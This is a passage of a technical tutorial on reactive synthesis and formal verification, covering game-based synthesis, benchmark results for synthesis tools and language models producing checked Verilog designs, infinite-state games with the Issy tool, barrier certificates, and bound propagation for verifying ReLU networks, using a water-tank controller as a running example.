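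GR(1), the restricted form of LTL from the previous section, avoids the translation. Its conditions on single steps already describe the game's states and moves, and its liveness conditions only require things to happen again and again. The arbiter fits this form if the engineer adds a variable for each open request and requires each variable to be false again and again. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number doubles with every yes-or-no variable, so 20 variables give about a million states.

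### Components that see only part of the system

So far, we have assumed that the system observes everything the environment does. If it observes only part, its strategy must give the same output after any two histories that produce the same observations. A solver handles this by replacing each state with the set of states consistent with the system's observations so far.

In a simplified version of the tank, levels are whole decimetres, users draw 0 or 1 per step, and the pump adds exactly 2 when it runs. The level is 5 when the camera fails. If the pump runs, the next level is 6 or 7, and if it then stays off, the level after that is 5, 6 or 7. Each step without a picture adds one possible level. Running the pump in only the first and third steps keeps the water in its band of 1 to 9 for eight steps, but by then every level in the band is possible. In the ninth step, running the pump could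 raise the water to 11, and leaving it off could let it fall to 0. No controller can guarantee more than eight steps, because after nine there are ten possible levels and the band contains only nine. The engineer therefore has to assume that the camera recovers in time.

This method makes the game larger. Nine levels form 511 non-empty sets, and $n$ states form $2^n - 1$. For LTL, the worst case remains doubly exponential.

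Synthesising several components together is harder still if each has an input that the others cannot read. In 1990, Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether components that meet a given specification exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) ever stops. No algorithm can do this for all machines.

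The construction makes two components print the machine's successive configurations (the contents of its memory after each step). The environment sends each component a start signal that the other cannot observe. The formula requires both to begin with the machine's initial configuration and to print the same thing if they started together. If one is a configuration ahead, it must print the correct successor of what the other prints. Neither component can distinguish these cases, so they can guarantee the formula only by printing the machine's true computation. The formula also requires the machine to stop eventually. Suitable components therefore exist exactly if the machine halts, so an algorithm for distributed synthesis would solve the halting problem.

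Pnueli and Rosner also showed that synthesis is decidable for strict chains, in which only the first component reads the environment and each component passes its output to the next. However, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. AI pipelines usually aren't strict chains. The tank's pipeline would stop being one if the solver had its own flow meter. The specification in the previous section avoids these difficulties because only one component, the decision logic, has to be synthesised.

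### What the tools achieve

In 2025 the LTL track of the annual synthesis competition contained 1,586 specifications, and each tool had 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per specification. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and an earlier version of SemML solved 1,295. Křetínský and colleagues report that an easily fixed fault made SemML crash on some of the new specifications, so the gap of two is weak evidence that ltlsynt is the better tool.

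*Natural Synthesis* gave the same specifications to language models, after removing names and comments that might have hinted at a solution. For each specification, the model had to write either a design in Verilog, a standard hardware description language, or an environment strategy proving that no design exists. A model checker then tested the result. If the result was wrong, the checker returned a counterexample and the language model tried again, up to twice.

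| Tool or model | Conditions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 2025 competition, 60 minutes | 1,297 |
| SemML, earlier version | 2025 competition, 60 minutes | 1,295 |
| SemML 2.0 | developers' own test, 30 minutes, circuits | 1,375 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | first attempt | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | after two rounds of counterexamples | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5 | after two rounds of counterexamples | 1,467 |

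GPT-5.5 clearly beat the competition's winner, and on a stricter task, since the competition asks for a circuit only if the specification is realizable. Its lead over the newer SemML 2.0 is smaller. In its fast mode, which produces larger circuits, SemML 2.0 solved 1,392 of the 1,585 specifications in its developers' test, as many as GPT-5.5 solved at its first attempt. GPT-5.5's remaining lead of 75 comes from the counterexamples. All these totals include many easy specifications. In the SemML test, four tools each solved 924 specifications in under 10 seconds, while 128 went unsolved by all four.

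The competition's specifications are public, so GPT-5.5's training data may have included some of them or their solutions. Removing the names would not prevent this. Such exposure would not make any accepted design less correct, but the model might do worse on an engineer's new specification. By contrast, the machine-learning models inside SemML were trained only on synthetic data.

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, reached a less favourable result with GPT-5, which solved 229 specifications. *Natural Synthesis* lists this as 229 out of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues posed only the 433 specifications that the competition marks as realizable, so the success rate was 53%. On the same 433, ltlsynt produced 396 solutions within 10 minutes each. The two experiments with language models differed in several ways:

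| | GPT-5.5 in *Natural Synthesis* | GPT-5 in Egolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 1,586, realizable or not | 433, all realizable |
| Reasoning setting | highest | medium |
| Attempts | one, then up to two repairs | one |
| Output language | Verilog | SMV, a model checker's input language, or AIGER, a list of logic gates |
| Limits | 10 minutes for the model checker | 16,384 output tokens, and 10 minutes for writing and checking together |

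The counterexamples and the higher reasoning setting do not explain most of the gap, since GPT-5.5 solved 1,287 specifications (81%) on the first attempt at its medium setting. The output language probably matters more. When GPT-5 had to write AIGER instead of SMV, it solved only 150 specifications, and syntax errors rose from 51 to 145. Token and time limits also mattered. Of the 204 failures in SMV, 72 hit the token limit and 41 hit the model checker's time limit, so some of those 41 designs may have been correct. The newer model or the different mix of specifications may explain the rest of the gap.

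The programme of SYNT (2026), a workshop on synthesis, lists a presentation of the 2026 competition results on 25 July but gives no scores.

### Why the generator may be unreliable

A language model can output a wrong design labelled as correct. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if a sound model checker decides whether to accept the design. Whether every run of the design $S$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$ depends only on $S$ and $\varphi$, so it doesn't matter whether a game solver or a language model produced $S$.

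Soundness matters especially because the generator can submit many designs. Suppose a test accepts each faulty design with probability 1%, independently of the others. A generator that submits 100 faulty designs gets at least one accepted with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With a sound checker, that probability is zero however many it submits.

A design written in SMV can reach a state with no next step. No infinite run continues from that state, so a formula about infinite runs can be true only because there are none to violate it. Egolf and colleagues therefore ran the model checker with an option that rejects such designs. They also checked that each accepted design was deterministic, and inspected four by hand because the automatic check ran out of time. The programs that translate a design into the model checker's input must also be checked, since the proof is about the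 translated version.

An unreliable generator makes the method incomplete, because it may never find a correct design even if one exists. Cosler and colleagues deal with this by running a conventional synthesis tool alongside a neural network and checking the network's designs with a model checker. The combination solved 31 more of the 2022 competition's specifications than the conventional tool Strix did alone.

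The argument for the checker fails when the checker examines only some of the cases that a claim covers. *Natural Synthesis* also asked for parameterised designs, in which one piece of Verilog must work for any number $n$ of clients. When given counterexamples, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 38.3 out of 57 such tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 35.7. "Solved" here means that the model checker accepted the design at selected sizes, up to the largest in the competition. These checks can refute a design, but they can't prove that it works at other sizes. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every parameterised design.

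Suppose an arbiter serves its clients in turn and keeps track of whose turn it is with a five-bit counter, which can hold 32 values. It passes every check up to 27 clients and still works for 32, but a 33rd client never gets a grant. An engineer who needs exactly 27 clients can set $n$ to 27 and have a full proof for that circuit. A claim about every $n$ needs a separate argument, such as induction on $n$.

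## Synthesising decision logic over numbers

The tank's level can take infinitely many values between 1 and 9 decimetres, so no program can list its states one by one, as it could for the arbiter. Solvers for such games instead work with sets of states, writing each set as a formula. For example, the formula $1 \le x \le 9$ stands for every level in the band.

### The tank as a game

A symbolic game has state variables, input variables and a formula that describes the permitted moves. The variables can be integers, real numbers or truth values. In each step the environment picks the inputs $i$, and the system then picks a next state $s'$ that the formula $\sigma(s, i, s')$ allows.

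The basic operation is the controllable predecessor. For a set $W$ of states, it returns the states from which the system can force the next state to lie in $W$. Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, define it in essentially this way:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(W) = \{\, s \mid \forall i:\ \varsigma(s,i) \to \exists s':\ \sigma(s,i,s') \wedge s' \in W \,\}$$

Here $\varsigma(s,i)$ means that the environment may pick $i$ in state $s$. The system moves second in this game, whereas the tank's decision logic has to set the pump before it knows the demand. An engineer can restore the right order by storing the pump command in the state, so that the system responds to one step's demand by choosing the command for the next step. With exact readings and an exact flow, the condition on the level is then

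$$\mathrm{CPre}(W) = \{\, x \mid \exists u \in \{0,2\}\ \forall d \in [0,1]:\ x + u - d \in W \,\}$$

To find the winning region, a solver starts with the whole band, $W_0 = [1,9]$, and in each round removes the levels from which the system cannot force the next level to stay in the set:

$$W_{n+1} = W_n \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_n)$$

With the pump off, the level falls by at most 1, so "off" is safe from 2 to 9. With the pump on, the level rises by 1 to 2, so "on" is safe from 1 to 7. Every level from 1 to 9 has at least one safe setting. The first round therefore removes nothing, and the solver stops with the whole band as the winning region.

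The calculation also gives the decision logic. The pump must run when the level is below 2 and stay off when it is above 7, and between those levels either setting is safe. A controller can therefore use a single threshold anywhere from 2 to 7. The choice of threshold becomes important once the readings contain an error $e$.

A solver does the same calculation by quantifier elimination, which turns a formula containing "for all" and "there exists" into an equivalent one without them. For the tank, this turns the condition on $u$ and $d$ into comparisons on $x$.

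### When users can draw 3

Now suppose that users can draw up to 3 in a step. The solver again starts with the band from 1 to 9, but this time every round removes something:

| Round | "Off" is safe for | "On" is safe for | Levels that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 9 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 9 |
| 3 | 6 to 9 | 4 to 7 | 4 to 9 |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 5 | 8 to 9 | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 and 8 to 9 |
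| 6 | none | none | none |

The region becomes empty in the sixth round, because the demand spreads the next level over a range of width 3 and both remaining pieces are narrower than that. The specification is therefore unrealizable from every starting level.

If a level remains after $n$ rounds, the system can also keep the level safe from there for at least $n$ steps. From 9, it can guarantee five steps but not six. Users can first draw 1.5, which lowers the level to 7.5. The pump must then stay off, because running it could raise the level to 9.5, and a draw of 3 lowers the level to 4.5. Even if the pump runs constantly from then on, users can lower the level by 1 in each step, to 0.5 in the sixth.

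An engineer could fix this with a stronger pump or by assuming a lower demand. If users draw at most 2, the whole band is winning again. If they can draw 2.001, the level falls by only 0.001 decimetres per step at full demand, and the solver takes 4,002 rounds to establish that no level is safe. The number of rounds depends on the numbers in the specification as well as its length.

### Iterations that never stop

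Some iterations never terminate. Suppose an engineer removes the tank's limits, so that $x$ can be any number, and requires only that the level eventually reach at least 2. Demand is still at most 1. The solver starts from the goal, and each round adds the levels from which the system can force the next level into the set found so far. The result is called an attractor. Running the pump raises the level by at least 1, so the first round gives $x \ge 1$, the second $x \ge 0$, the third $x \ge -1$, and so on. The system wins from every level, but the solver would need infinitely many rounds to find them all.

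A person can see immediately that the system can eventually reach level 2, because it can raise the level by at least 1 per step while the level is below 2. This is a ranking argument, which relies on a quantity that the system can force down by at least a fixed amount per step until it reaches the goal. Here that quantity is the distance $2 - x$.

Heim and Dimitrova (2023), in *Solving Infinite-State Games via Acceleration (Full Version)*, built such arguments into a game solver. They call the method acceleration, because it adds infinitely many states to the attractor at once. An acceleration lemma has three parts, which for the tank are:

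- the base, $x \ge 2$, which the solver must already have in the attractor;
- the step, $x' \ge x + 1$, which the system must be able to force from every state outside the base;
- the conclusion, "true", which describes the states to add, in this case all of them.

The solver has to check that the system can force the step. For the tank, it checks whether some pump setting $u$ gives $x + u - d \ge x + 1$ for every $d$ from 0 to 1, and $u = 2$ does. The fixed amount in the step matters when $x$ is a real number, because if the lemma required only $x' > x$, the level could go from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on without ever reaching 2.

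In Heim and Dimitrova's example game, the right move depends on the input. In each step the environment picks an integer $i$, and the system either adds $i$ to $x$ or subtracts it. The system wins when $x$ is at most 42 or the environment picks 0. Ordinary iteration produces $x \le 42$, $x \le 43$, $x \le 44$ and so on. But the system can lower $x$ whenever $i$ is not 0, by subtracting a positive $i$ or adding a negative one, so a single lemma proves that it wins from every value of $x$.

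If picking 0 no longer ended the game, the environment could pick it forever and $x$ would never fall. The game would still contain a loop that lowers $x$, but the system could not force the play to follow it. Acceleration methods for verifying finished programs avoid this difficulty because a finished program has no opponent. A game solver has to solve a smaller game for each loop to find out whether a player can enforce the step.

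Acceleration cannot work in every case, because no algorithm can solve all games over integers. This again follows from the halting problem. A program with two whole-number counters can simulate any Turing machine, even if it can only add 1, subtract 1 and test for 0. A symbolic game can simulate such a program using two integer variables for the counters and a third for the current line, leaving neither player any real choice. The system can then reach the final line if and only if the program halts. Each round of the iteration is computable in this game, but no algorithm can always determine whether the rounds will ever reach the answer.

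### Three families of method

Since no method can be complete, tools differ mainly in which games defeat them.

Abstraction replaces each comparison, such as $x > 7$, with a true-or-false variable so that an ordinary LTL synthesis tool can be used. Křetínský and colleagues mention this use as one reason faster LTL synthesis matters. For the tank, the LTL tool may at first report that the environment wins by making the level jump from below 2 to above 9 in one step. An SMT solver checks this strategy against the equation $x' = x + u - d$ and finds that the jump is impossible. The procedure then adds a constraint that rules out the jump and runs LTL synthesis again.

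This works well if a few facts are enough. In the game without limits, however, the tool may learn that pumping from 1 reaches 2, then that pumping from 0 reaches 1, and so on without end. The tool *sweap* can avoid this in some games by also learning liveness facts, such as that the tank's level cannot stay below 2 forever if the pump always runs.

Constraint solving treats the winning region as an unknown. For the tank's safety requirement, the solver searches for a formula $W(x)$ such that every level in $W$ is between 1 and 9, and at every level in $W$ some pump setting keeps the next level in $W$ whatever the demand. The formula $1 \le x \le 9$ meets both conditions. This approach needs no rounds, but the solver has to find the right formula among infinitely many candidates. One early method required the engineer to supply a template for the solution, and these templates could be complex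 even for small games.

Fixpoint methods compute the rounds described above and stop when nothing changes. *Formal Techniques for Realizability Checking and Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems* (Katis, 2020) presents a fully automatic method of this kind for contracts over integers and reals. Katis developed it to overcome soundness problems in his earlier algorithm, which used $k$-induction, a way of proving a property by reasoning about $k$ consecutive steps. Acceleration extends fixpoint methods to games in which the rounds would otherwise never end.

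### What Issy can solve

The tank specification is written in the language of Issy, a synthesis tool from the accelerated fixpoint family. Issy lets an engineer write part of a specification as temporal formulas and part as a game. A game usually makes it easier to describe which moves a robot has in each phase of its work, while a formula is better for describing its overall mission. Issy translates the formulas into automata and combines them with the game. Before the solver looks for a winning strategy, Issy can also simplify the result by reasoning about the numbers in it.

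Heim and Dimitrova use the load-balancing example to show what acceleration adds. The system must bring both loads to zero while keeping each at most twice the other. Issy first finds a ranking argument proving that the system can bring both loads into the range from 0.3 to 0.9. From there, the system can reach zero in a bounded number of steps, which ordinary rounds can establish.

The earlier prototype left the whole lemma as an unknown for an SMT solver to fill in, and could not solve this example in a reasonable time. Issy can instead use geometric acceleration, which measures the distance to the goal and searches for states from which a player can force that distance down.

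They tested Issy on 95 games and 102 temporal-logic specifications, with one processor core, 4 GB of memory and 20 minutes for each run. The numbers solved were:

| Issy's settings | Games (of 95) | Temporal logic (of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier acceleration | 62 | 36 |
| Geometric acceleration | 89 | 62 |
| Geometric acceleration with simplification | not applicable | 73 |

"Solved" means that Issy determined whether a specification is realizable. Producing a program is harder because it requires an explicit rule for computing a suitable next value for every input, while a realizability proof only has to show that such a value exists. Using geometric acceleration, Issy found 130 specifications realizable across the benchmarks and produced C programs for 106 of them within the limits. The proof also assumes exact numbers, but the C program may round.

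Heim and Dimitrova conclude that Issy mostly outperforms earlier tools, but their comparison favours it in two ways. For each specification they report the fastest of up to four settings, though a user would not know in advance which is fastest. They also compare Issy's times for checking realizability with *sweap*'s times for complete synthesis.

### Building larger arguments from smaller ones

Some games need a ranking argument with more than one quantity. For example, suppose a machine has $y$ jobs left and its current job needs $x$ more minutes. When a job ends, $y$ falls by 1 and the environment chooses any length for the next job. The total time therefore can't be bounded in advance, but the work must still end, because in every minute either $y$ falls, or $y$ stays the same and $x$ falls. This argument is called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words in the same way, by their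 first letter and then by the next letter only to break ties.

Heim and Dimitrova (2026) report in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* that existing tools fail on a small game with this structure because there are too many possible combinations of argument and strategy. Their extension of Issy builds the argument from two simple lemmas, one for $x$ and one for $y$. Each lemma has a fourth part, called "stay", which describes steps that neither make nor lose progress, so progress on $y$ can pause while $x$ falls. The tool can also require progress on several quantities together, insert one argument as a stage of another, or restrict a lemma to part of the state space.

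The extension can also reuse arguments. In one example, a counter must never fall below −200, and the play must return to a certain location repeatedly. The solver has to prove that it can reach that location with the counter at −200 or more, then at −199 or more, and so on up to 0, using the same reasoning each time. With an enforcement summary, the solver does this reasoning once with a placeholder for the goal, then only fills in each new goal.

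The test used 239 benchmarks from the literature, with 20 minutes and 6 GB of memory per run. Summaries were switched off because they would have added overhead.

| Tool | Benchmarks it could take | Solved | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular acceleration | 239 | 195 | 13 |
| Issy | 239 | 191 | 3 |
| Issy without acceleration | 239 | 113 | 1 |
| MuVal (constraint solving) | 239 | 84 | 4 |
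| Syntheos (abstraction) | 180 | 47 | 0 |
| sweap (abstraction) | 206 | 20 | 6 |

Issy's total is what remains after 32 timeouts and 16 runs without a result. Acceleration adds 78 benchmarks, and the modular version adds only four more. The low score for *sweap* is weak evidence against it because the tool does not support unbounded inputs. An automatic translation had to spread each such input over several steps, which can slow the tool down.

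Heim and Dimitrova used automatic translations because they had found serious mistakes in earlier manual translations, including false assumptions that made the specification vacuously true. The 2025 comparison of Issy with *sweap* relied on manual translations, so some of its results may be unreliable.

The modular method did better on new benchmarks, many of which only it could solve, but its developers had designed these to need complicated arguments. Summaries cut the solving time for one game from 813 seconds to 55, but another game that took 63 seconds without them timed out with them. On a third game, the standard version of Issy took 45 seconds and the modular version took 1,160, probably because the search spent its time on combinations that did not lead to a solution.

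### Leaving a number open

An engineer may want one controller for tanks of every height, or for tracks of every length. Maderbacher and Bloem give the example of a robot that moves along a track between a loading zone at position *min* and an unloading zone at *max*. In each step the robot can move one place left or right or stay still, while wind pushes it by up to one place. It must visit both zones again and again, provided the wind keeps changing direction.

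The method first synthesises controllers for a few particular tracks. It compares these controllers and replaces the numbers that differ between them with expressions in *min* and *max*, which gives a general controller. It then proposes an invariant (a condition that holds throughout every run) and a ranking function, and checks whether they prove the general controller correct for all tracks. If the check finds a track for which the proof fails, the method adds a controller for that track to its examples.

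For the robot, the method produces a short program. On the way to *min*, the robot moves left only if the move and the wind's push together will not take it past *min*. Otherwise, it lets the wind carry it. This program is proved correct for every size, unlike the arbiters, which were verified by model checking only at selected sizes. However, the method may run forever, because this problem is also undecidable.

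### Continuous motion

The tank's equation gives the state one step at a time, but a vehicle or an aircraft is usually described by a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at every moment. One way to return to a finite game is to divide the states into a grid of cells. For each cell and each control setting, a program computes all the cells the system might reach after a short time. The environment then chooses among those cells, and an ordinary game solver can solve the resulting game.

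A controller that wins on the grid also wins in the original system, because the grid only gives the environment extra options. However, a coarse grid can rule out a controller that wins in the original system. Suppose the tank's band were only 1 to 4, with demand again at most 1. Running the pump below 2 and leaving it off otherwise keeps the water in the band. A grid with two cells, from 1 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 4, is too coarse to represent this controller. In the lower cell, "off" could take the water to 0 and "on" could take it to 4.5, so neither setting is safe for the whole cell. Three cells of width 1 are enough to find the controller.

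Fine grids grow quickly as variables are added. With 50 cells per variable, the tank's level needs 50 cells, and a system with six variables needs $50^6$, or about 16 billion. A quadcopter has twelve variables, for its position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity, and would need $50^{12}$ cells, or about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$. Storing one bit for each of them would take about 30 million terabytes.

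A certificate function avoids the grid. It assigns a number to each state, and simple conditions on that number prove something about every run. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, collect such functions for several kinds of property. For safety they use a barrier certificate $B$, which must meet three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
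&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every starting state,}\\
&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe state,}\\
&\dot B(x) < 0 && \text{wherever } B(x) = 0
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. A run starts where $B$ is at most 0, and to become unsafe it would have to pass through a state where $B$ is 0. $B$ is falling at every such state, so the run cannot become unsafe.

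To try this on the tank, suppose that users draw a steady 0.5 per minute and that the pump's flow is adjustable. The controller sets it to $0.5 + (5-x)/8$, so the level changes at the rate $\dot x = (5-x)/8$. If the level starts between 4 and 6, the function $B(x) = (x-5)^2 - 9$ proves that it never reaches 1 or 9:

- For starting levels from 4 to 6, $B$ is at most −8.
- At 1 and 9 it is 7, and beyond them it is larger.
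- It is 0 at levels 2 and 8, where $\dot B = 2(x-5)\,\dot x = -(x-5)^2/4 = -2.25$.

A Lyapunov function proves stability, which means here that the system settles at a rest point. It must be 0 at that point, and everywhere else it must be positive and decrease as the system runs. For the tank, $V(x) = (x-5)^2$ meets all three conditions and proves that the level approaches 5.

This barrier certificate depends on the steady demand. If users drew no water at level 8, no pump setting could lower the level, so $\dot B$ could not be negative there. A certificate for varying demand has to meet its conditions for every demand.

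Finding certificates by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so Edwards and colleagues train a neural network as the candidate certificate, along with a controller if the system needs one. An SMT solver then searches for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If it finds one, the tool adds that state and others nearby to the training data and retrains the network. Like the language models that propose circuits, the network doesn't have to be reliable, because a sound checker verifies each candidate before it is accepted.

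Edwards and colleagues ran their tool, Fossil 2.0, ten times on each benchmark. It found a valid certificate in every run for most benchmarks and in half the runs for the hardest. The reported benchmarks have two or three state variables, except for one with eight, where seven of ten runs succeeded in an average of 52 seconds. They warn that the SMT solver generally scales poorly with the number of variables. If the search finds no certificate, the property may still hold.

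### The limits of the arithmetic

All these methods have to decide whether formulas about numbers are satisfiable, and the difficulty depends on what the formulas contain:

| Formulas with | Does an algorithm decide all of them? |
|---|---|
| addition and comparison, over integers or reals | yes |
| multiplication as well, over the reals | yes, but the general procedure takes doubly exponential time in the worst case |
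| multiplication as well, over the integers | no |
| multiplication and sine, over the reals | no |

Adding multiplication makes arithmetic undecidable over the integers but not over the reals. Polynomial equations over the integers can encode the halting problem. An equation such as $x^2 = 2$ is easier to solve if $x$ can be any real number.

Adding sine to real arithmetic brings back that problem, because formulas can then define the integers. The number $\pi$ is the only solution of $\sin p = 0$ between 3 and 4, and the solutions of $\sin y = 0$ are exactly the integer multiples of $\pi$. A formula can therefore require $y/p$ to be an integer, and so express any polynomial equation over the integers. An algorithm for real formulas with sine would also decide those equations, which no algorithm can do. This affects practical systems, since the equations for a turning vehicle normally contain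 sines and cosines.

The tank needs only addition and comparison, the arithmetic that the 2026 extension of Issy also focuses on. Fossil 2.0 uses the SMT solver Z3 for polynomials and the solver dReal for functions such as sine and exponentials. If every variable has a bounded range, dReal can always reach an answer because it solves a slightly easier problem. The user chooses a small tolerance $\delta$, and dReal answers either that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is exact, or that it becomes satisfiable if its conditions are relaxed by up to $\delta$.

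When a tool searches for violations, this error is on the safe side. If dReal finds no violation, there is none, but a violation it reports may be false. Suppose the tank's pump runs at levels up to 7. If nobody draws water, the level can reach exactly 9, which is allowed. With a tolerance of 0.01, the solver may still report that the level exceeds 9. If the pump runs only up to 6.9, the highest level is 8.9 and the false report disappears. A design with no margin can therefore be correct and still fail this check, and Fossil may keep rejecting a valid certificate for the same reason.

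A Lyapunov function and its rate of change are both 0 at the rest point, so this difficulty always arises there. When Edwards and colleagues use dReal to check a Lyapunov function, they leave out a very small region around that point, so the proof covers the approach to the region but not behaviour inside it.

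## Proving bounds on a neural network

The tank's decision logic relies on the assumption that the network's reading differs from the true level by at most $e$. If the pump runs for readings below 4.5 decimetres and its flow is exact, any $e$ up to 2.5 is small enough, because the pump then never runs above a level of 7 and never stays off below 2. Whether the network's error stays within 2.5 is a question about the network alone. A neural network verifier tries to answer it for a stated set of pictures. The general form of its query is

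$$\forall p \in D:\ f(p) \in S$$

where $f$ is the network, $D$ is a set of inputs and $S$ is the set of permitted outputs. For a photograph taken at level 5, $D$ could contain every picture that differs from it by at most one brightness step in each pixel value, and $S$ would be the interval from 2.5 to 7.5.

Most research concerns a similar query, whether a classifier gives the same class to every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. This property is called robustness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reduces the query to the general form by adding a last layer that subtracts every other class's score from the original class's score. The network is robust at that input if none of the differences can be negative.

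A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown", usually with a counterexample if the result is "false". It is sound if every property for which it returns "true" holds, so a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. It is complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds.

### The network as a formula

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. A common choice is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main methods:

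$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Here $x$ is a single number, and its absolute value $y$ never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5.

For an SMT solver, each neuron becomes a choice between two cases. With $a$ and $b$ for the two neurons' outputs, the formula is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big((x \ge 0 \wedge a = x) \vee (x < 0 \wedge a = 0)\big)\\
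\wedge\;&\big((x \le 0 \wedge b = -x) \vee (x > 0 \wedge b = 0)\big)\\
\wedge\;& -1 \le x \le 1 \;\wedge\; a + b > 1.5
\end{aligned}$$

The last condition is satisfied only if the property is violated. The sum $a + b$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive, $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and 0 when $x$ is 0. None of these values can exceed 1, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1. A mixed-integer program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The first neuron becomes

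$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge x,\quad a \le \delta,\quad a \le x + 1 - \delta,\quad \delta \in \{0,1\}$$

These inequalities force $a = x$ when $\delta = 1$ and $a = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. They work only because $x$ lies between −1 and 1. In a larger network, a tool must first find such limits for the input of every neuron it encodes, and loose limits make the program harder to solve.

### Pushing bounds through the layers

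Bound propagation avoids choosing between cases. The simplest version passes intervals from layer to layer. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between 0 and 2. This interval is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it contains every possible output and some impossible ones. It is too loose to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5 because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. It therefore allows both outputs to be 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at once.

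Linear bounds on $a$ and $b$ retain their dependence on $x$. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so $a \le (x+1)/2$, and similarly $b \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the property.

The lower bounds allow a choice of slopes. For any slopes $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, $a \ge sx$ and $b \ge -tx$, so $y \ge (s-t)x$. Equal slopes give the exact bound $y \ge 0$, while $s = 1$ and $t = 0$ give only $y \ge -1$. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves such slopes by gradient steps, much as training improves a network's weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner.

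Linear bounds can be too loose to prove a true property even when their slopes are well chosen. Suppose two neurons both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the network subtracts the second from the first, so its output is always 0. At $x = 0$, the linear bounds still allow the first neuron to return 0.5 and the second to return 0, so they cannot prove that the output is below 0.5.

### Branch and bound

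A branch-and-bound tool first computes bounds for the whole input set. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, and a quick search finds no counterexample, the tool divides the set and repeats the process on each part.

In the first example, splitting at $x = 0$ makes even the interval method succeed. For $x$ from 0 to 1, the input of the second neuron is never positive, so its output is 0. The first neuron's output is between 0 and 1, and so is $y$. The other half gives the same result by symmetry. The two halves cover every input, so $y$ is at most 1.5. The same split works for the subtraction example, since both neurons are linear in each half and their outputs cancel exactly.

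Splitting input ranges works well when a network has only a few inputs. In a picture with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. Tools can instead split on a neuron, assuming in one branch that its input is at least 0 and in the other at most 0. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

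### Why the cases can multiply

A neuron is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative within the set being considered. Each undecided neuron is either on or off, so $k$ of them have up to $2^k$ combinations, which is over a billion for $k = 30$. Many of these combinations may be impossible. The first example has two undecided neurons and four combinations, but only two of the combinations matter.

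The number of cases a tool must examine also depends on how tight its bounds are. Suppose a network adds up $k$ copies of the example, each with its own input between −1 and 1. The sum is at most $k$, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of $2k$. Splitting one input at 0 lowers that bound by 1, so proving the exact limit this way requires splitting all $k$ inputs in every branch, producing $2^k$ boxes. Linear bounds give the limit $k$ without any splitting.

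No known method avoids the explosion for every network. Szász and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks, or more precisely searching for a counterexample, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

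Verifying ReLU networks is hard in general because any 3-SAT problem can be translated into a verification problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$u$ or $v$ or not $w$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(w - u - v)$ returns 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output subtracts the values of all these neurons from 1, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2u - 1)$ for every variable $u$. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The clauses can therefore all be satisfied if and only if some input in this range makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would thus give a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found such a solver.

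The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how the network is written. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron returns $z$. It can be replaced with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2$, which gives the same result but contains two undecided neurons. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites networks on this principle to create harder tests for verifiers.

Large problems can be tractable even when the worst case is hard. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, and four tools solved all of them.

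### What verifiers can solve

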